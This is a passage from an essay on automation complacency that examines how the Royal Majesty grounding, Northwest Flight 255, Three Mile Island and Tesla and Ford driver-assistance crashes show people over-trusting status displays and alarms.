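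The officers had some reason to trust the alarm. When something had blocked the GPS signal on earlier voyages, the map had jumped erratically for a few minutes and the alarm had usually sounded. The failures they knew about had been easy to notice, so they would naturally have thought that the alarm caught nearly all failures. The NTSB accepts that they probably did not know about the alarm's limitation, but still judges that they should not have relied on the alarm alone. It compares their behaviour to the reversal that Wiener and Curry warned of, in which a backup becomes the primary device.

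### What the officers could have checked

Every hour the officers went to the GPS receiver and copied its coordinates onto a paper chart. All testified that they never saw the letters "SOL" and "DR" before the grounding, though they knew what the letters meant. They seem to have read the numbers and ignored the rest of the screen, which was about three inches high. The students in Berlin similarly opened every gauge they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. The captain had asked for the hourly chart work as a check on the system, but the positions on the chart came from the same receiver as the map, so the work could not serve that purpose.

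A second receiver used Loran-C, a separate navigation system that uses radio stations on land. It gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the positions from the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, they should have been about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

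The ship also had a depth alarm, which the crew normally set to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. Somebody had left it at zero, the setting for harbours. Set to three metres, it might have alerted the officer on watch up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

Other clues came from outside the ship. At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar target roughly when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he saw no need to confirm it because the GPS put the ship on track. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". His lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high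 red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged each report but didn't act on it. The red lights were on Nantucket, and ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see them.

The second officer acted like a driver who feels a twitch in the steering, sees a full green bar and goes back to her game. He had evidence that something was wrong, but he seems to have trusted the display over it. The NTSB describes the officers as "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". This is probably the best evidence from outside the laboratory that a normal reading can lead somebody to dismiss a warning sign he has already noticed, but it is one man's testimony after an accident. He had been on the ship for less than six weeks and had lied to his captain about the buoy, so he may also have been reluctant to admit he was unsure.

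The NTSB reports that more than 34 hours, the length of the whole voyage, passed before anyone noticed the problem, though by the NTSB's own timings the GPS had been without satellites for about 33 and a half. With either figure, the charge of complacency is easier to defend here than for any of the drivers in the simulators. The error grew slowly, so one careful comparison per watch would have been enough to catch it. The officers were in the chart room every hour anyway, and ordinary seamanship includes using at least two independent sources of position.

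The NTSB gave the probable cause as the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them adequately in it, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. It called for alarms that keep sounding until somebody silences them, and for autopilots that compare several independent receivers. The manufacturer's own manual had already warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

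### A take-off warning without power

Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed just after taking off from Detroit on 16 August 1987, killing 154 people on board and two on the ground. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988), the pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the wing-edge surfaces that add lift at low speed.

The aircraft had a warning system that should have sounded an alarm when the pilots advanced the throttles for take-off with the flaps in the wrong position, but it had no electrical power and stayed silent. Investigators worked this out partly from the cockpit recording, which contains only one of the two stall alarms. The missing alarm used the same power supply as the warning system. They traced the loss of power to a circuit breaker but could not determine whether somebody had opened it, it had tripped or it had failed internally.

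The warning system had its own monitor, a light that came on if the unit failed. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1988) explains why the light did not help. The manufacturer had installed it for maintenance, so that mechanics could meet an aircraft with a replacement unit. If the light had also reported a loss of outside power, mechanics would have replaced working units, so the designers left that fault out. This made sense for maintenance, but pilots could lose several warnings at once without being told. Bainbridge's "alarms on alarms" would have needed at least one more layer to catch this. The NTSB wanted the light to cover both kinds of fault.

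The system had worked earlier that evening, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit heard it after the aircraft landed at Saginaw, Michigan, before flying back to Detroit. According to *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents*, a series by the American pilots' association AOPA, the airline required crews to test the warning when they first received an aircraft. This crew had received theirs in Minneapolis, three flights earlier, so they did not have to test it again. The Federal Aviation Administration later required a test before every take-off.

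The pilots had about ten minutes between starting to taxi and applying take-off power. The flap handle and flap indicators were in front of them, and the flaps were the first item on the taxi checklist, which they skipped. They were dealing with a change of runway, a new weather report and a missed turning. During the take-off run, the flap indicators were outside the area pilots normally watch.

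### Did the crew rely on the warning?

In its 1988 report on Flight 255, the NTSB found "no indication" that the pilots had neglected the flaps because they expected the system to warn them. It attributed the omission to distraction, habit and poor discipline with checklists. But in its 1997 report on the Royal Majesty, the NTSB described Flight 255 as another case of a backup becoming the primary device and wrote that the crew "apparently relied" on the warning instead of checking the flaps, citing only the 1988 report. The earlier judgement seems more reliable because it came from the people who had examined the evidence in detail. Writers on complacency who use Flight 255 as an example therefore have weaker support than the later report suggests.

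The silence may still have done harm after the mistake. The NTSB reasoned that the silence would have strengthened the pilots' belief that the flaps were out. When the stall alarms began at lift-off, the pilots probably thought they had met wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, which other crews had reported that evening. The recovery procedure for wind shear does not involve moving the flaps. The pilots had only 14 seconds of flight to think of another explanation.

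The investigation found clearer evidence of reliance among other crews. Some Northwest pilots would push a throttle forward briefly while taxiing, and if no alarm sounded, they assumed the aircraft was ready for take-off. They did this because very small errors in the trim setting could trigger the alarm on the runway and force them to abandon the take-off. One of the airline's check pilots recommended the practice. But an alarm without power is silent wherever the flaps are set, so the test could not distinguish a correctly set aircraft from one with a dead alarm.

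A University of Miami professor gave the inquiry another example. During a climb or descent, one pilot is supposed to announce when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. An automatic alert sounds at 700 feet in case both pilots have lost track. The professor testified that pilots often waited for the alert before saying "a thousand to go". They had formed a habit of letting the backup prompt them, although their duty was to make the call before it sounded.

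### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened to let off pressure in the reactor's cooling system, as it should have, and then stuck open. The President's Commission that investigated found that the valve's light in the control room showed only whether the control system had sent the signal to close it. The light therefore indicated a closed valve while cooling water continued to escape.

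Nobody stopped the leak for more than two hours. The operators could have inferred the leak from other instruments, including the temperature in the pipe beyond the valve, but they attributed the high readings there to a smaller leak they already knew about. The President's Commission concluded that equipment failures had helped hide the plant's true state, that the operators' training had left them unprepared, and that their mistakes turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident.

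The operators do not fit the usual picture of complacency, because they were dealing with more than a hundred alarms in the first few minutes. They also had less chance than the ship's officers to realise what their indicator left out, unless somebody had taught them how the light was wired. A light that shows the command sent to a valve looks exactly like one that shows the valve's position, and the two agree whenever the valve works.

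### Confidence and status

The signals in these accidents reported quite different things, and only some of them bear closely on confidence indicators.

| Signal | What it reported | Reading during the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Map on the Royal Majesty | Where the system placed the ship | Normal |
| Letters on the GPS receiver | How the receiver was working out the position | Correct, but nobody noticed |
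| Position-fix alarm | Whether two estimates of position disagreed | Silent |
| Take-off warning on Flight 255 | Whether the pilots had prepared the aircraft | Silent, without power |
| Valve light at Three Mile Island | Which command the valve had received | "Closed" |

The position-fix alarm comes closest to a confidence indicator, because agreement between two independent estimates is a reason to believe both. It is also the clearest silent failure of the five. The letters on the receiver indicated reliability more crudely, but correctly. If they had been in large type on the main console, the ship would probably have reached Boston. The other three signals reported a position, the state of the aircraft and a command. People can read any of these as assurance that all is well, which suggests that the problem can occur even when a display doesn't mention confidence.

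Investigators write reports about groundings, but not about voyages on which an alarm sounds and an officer corrects the fault. The Royal Majesty's alarm had caught several earlier GPS failures, and we know about them only because the ship later ran aground. We therefore can't use accident reports to determine what share of failures an indicator catches, or whether a ship without the alarm would have fared better. Its officers might have compared the two receivers more often, or they might have trusted the map just as much.

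Hindsight also makes the clues look more obvious than they were. Two hours before a cruise ship ran aground, a fishing boat tried to warn its crew by radio that the ship was in an unusual place. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond, because the call did not sound urgent and gave a position about 17 miles from where he believed the ship was.

### Driver assistance on real roads

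The status symbols in production cars, which show that the system is on or has found lane lines, resemble the valve light more than a confidence bar. Researchers can film people who drive these cars every day, which avoids the artificial stakes of a simulator. Morando and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2021 that Tesla drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, than after they switched it off. Many of the long glances were downwards or towards the central screen.

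This is good evidence that people check the road less when the car is steering. It doesn't show that the status symbols were responsible, because nobody in the study used Autopilot without them. Field studies also seldom record what the panel displayed at each moment.

Crash investigations can sometimes establish what warnings the driver received. In March 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane into the wedge of road between the motorway and a left-hand exit, accelerated and hit the barrier at the end. The driver died. Federal investigators found that the car gave no alert as it left the lane and that its collision warning and automatic brakes did not activate. The driver had probably been playing a game on his phone. The car's drift was very similar to the one in the Iowa simulator, but on a real road at about 70 miles an hour. We can't tell from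 the absence of an alert what the screen was showing. A driver comparing the screen with the road could have spotted the mistake if it drew the edges of the wedge as his lane, but not if it showed only a symbol indicating that Autopilot was on.

Hands-free systems add a message that is even easier to misread. Ford's BlueCruise shows on the instrument panel when drivers may take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways, and a camera checks that they keep their eyes on the road. In early 2024, Fords using the system hit stationary vehicles at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The hands-free message means only that the system is running on a suitable road, but a driver who is told she can let go of the wheel could reasonably assume that the car has also detected anything stopped in the lane ahead.

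### Learning the timing of attention reminders

Many cars with these systems remind drivers to pay attention. Some check for hands on the wheel, others for eyes on the road, and most sound a louder alert if the driver ignores the first. These reminders are only an analogy for a confidence indicator, because they track the driver's attention rather than the car's performance, but they do show how people adapt to a signal they encounter every day.

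The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, described one such study in 2024. Fourteen people who were new to Autopilot drove a Tesla for a month and received nearly 4,000 reminders. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and the number of reminders that escalated fell by 64% after the first week. But the drivers also became more likely to look away or do something else just before a reminder and soon after it, because they had learned how little the car required of them. A manufacturer that looked only at the fall in escalations could wrongly conclude that its customers were becoming more attentive.

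In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a road near Williston, Florida. The driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. It had reminded him several times to hold the wheel, and each time he had done enough to keep the system running. The car did not detect the lorry and gave no warning before the crash.

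The drivers in the insurers' study could learn the reminders so well because their own behaviour triggered them dozens of times a week. A confidence indicator would be harder to learn because its warnings would depend on the road and might be rare. Drivers could still learn that nothing bad happens when they look away between warnings, which would be true on most days.
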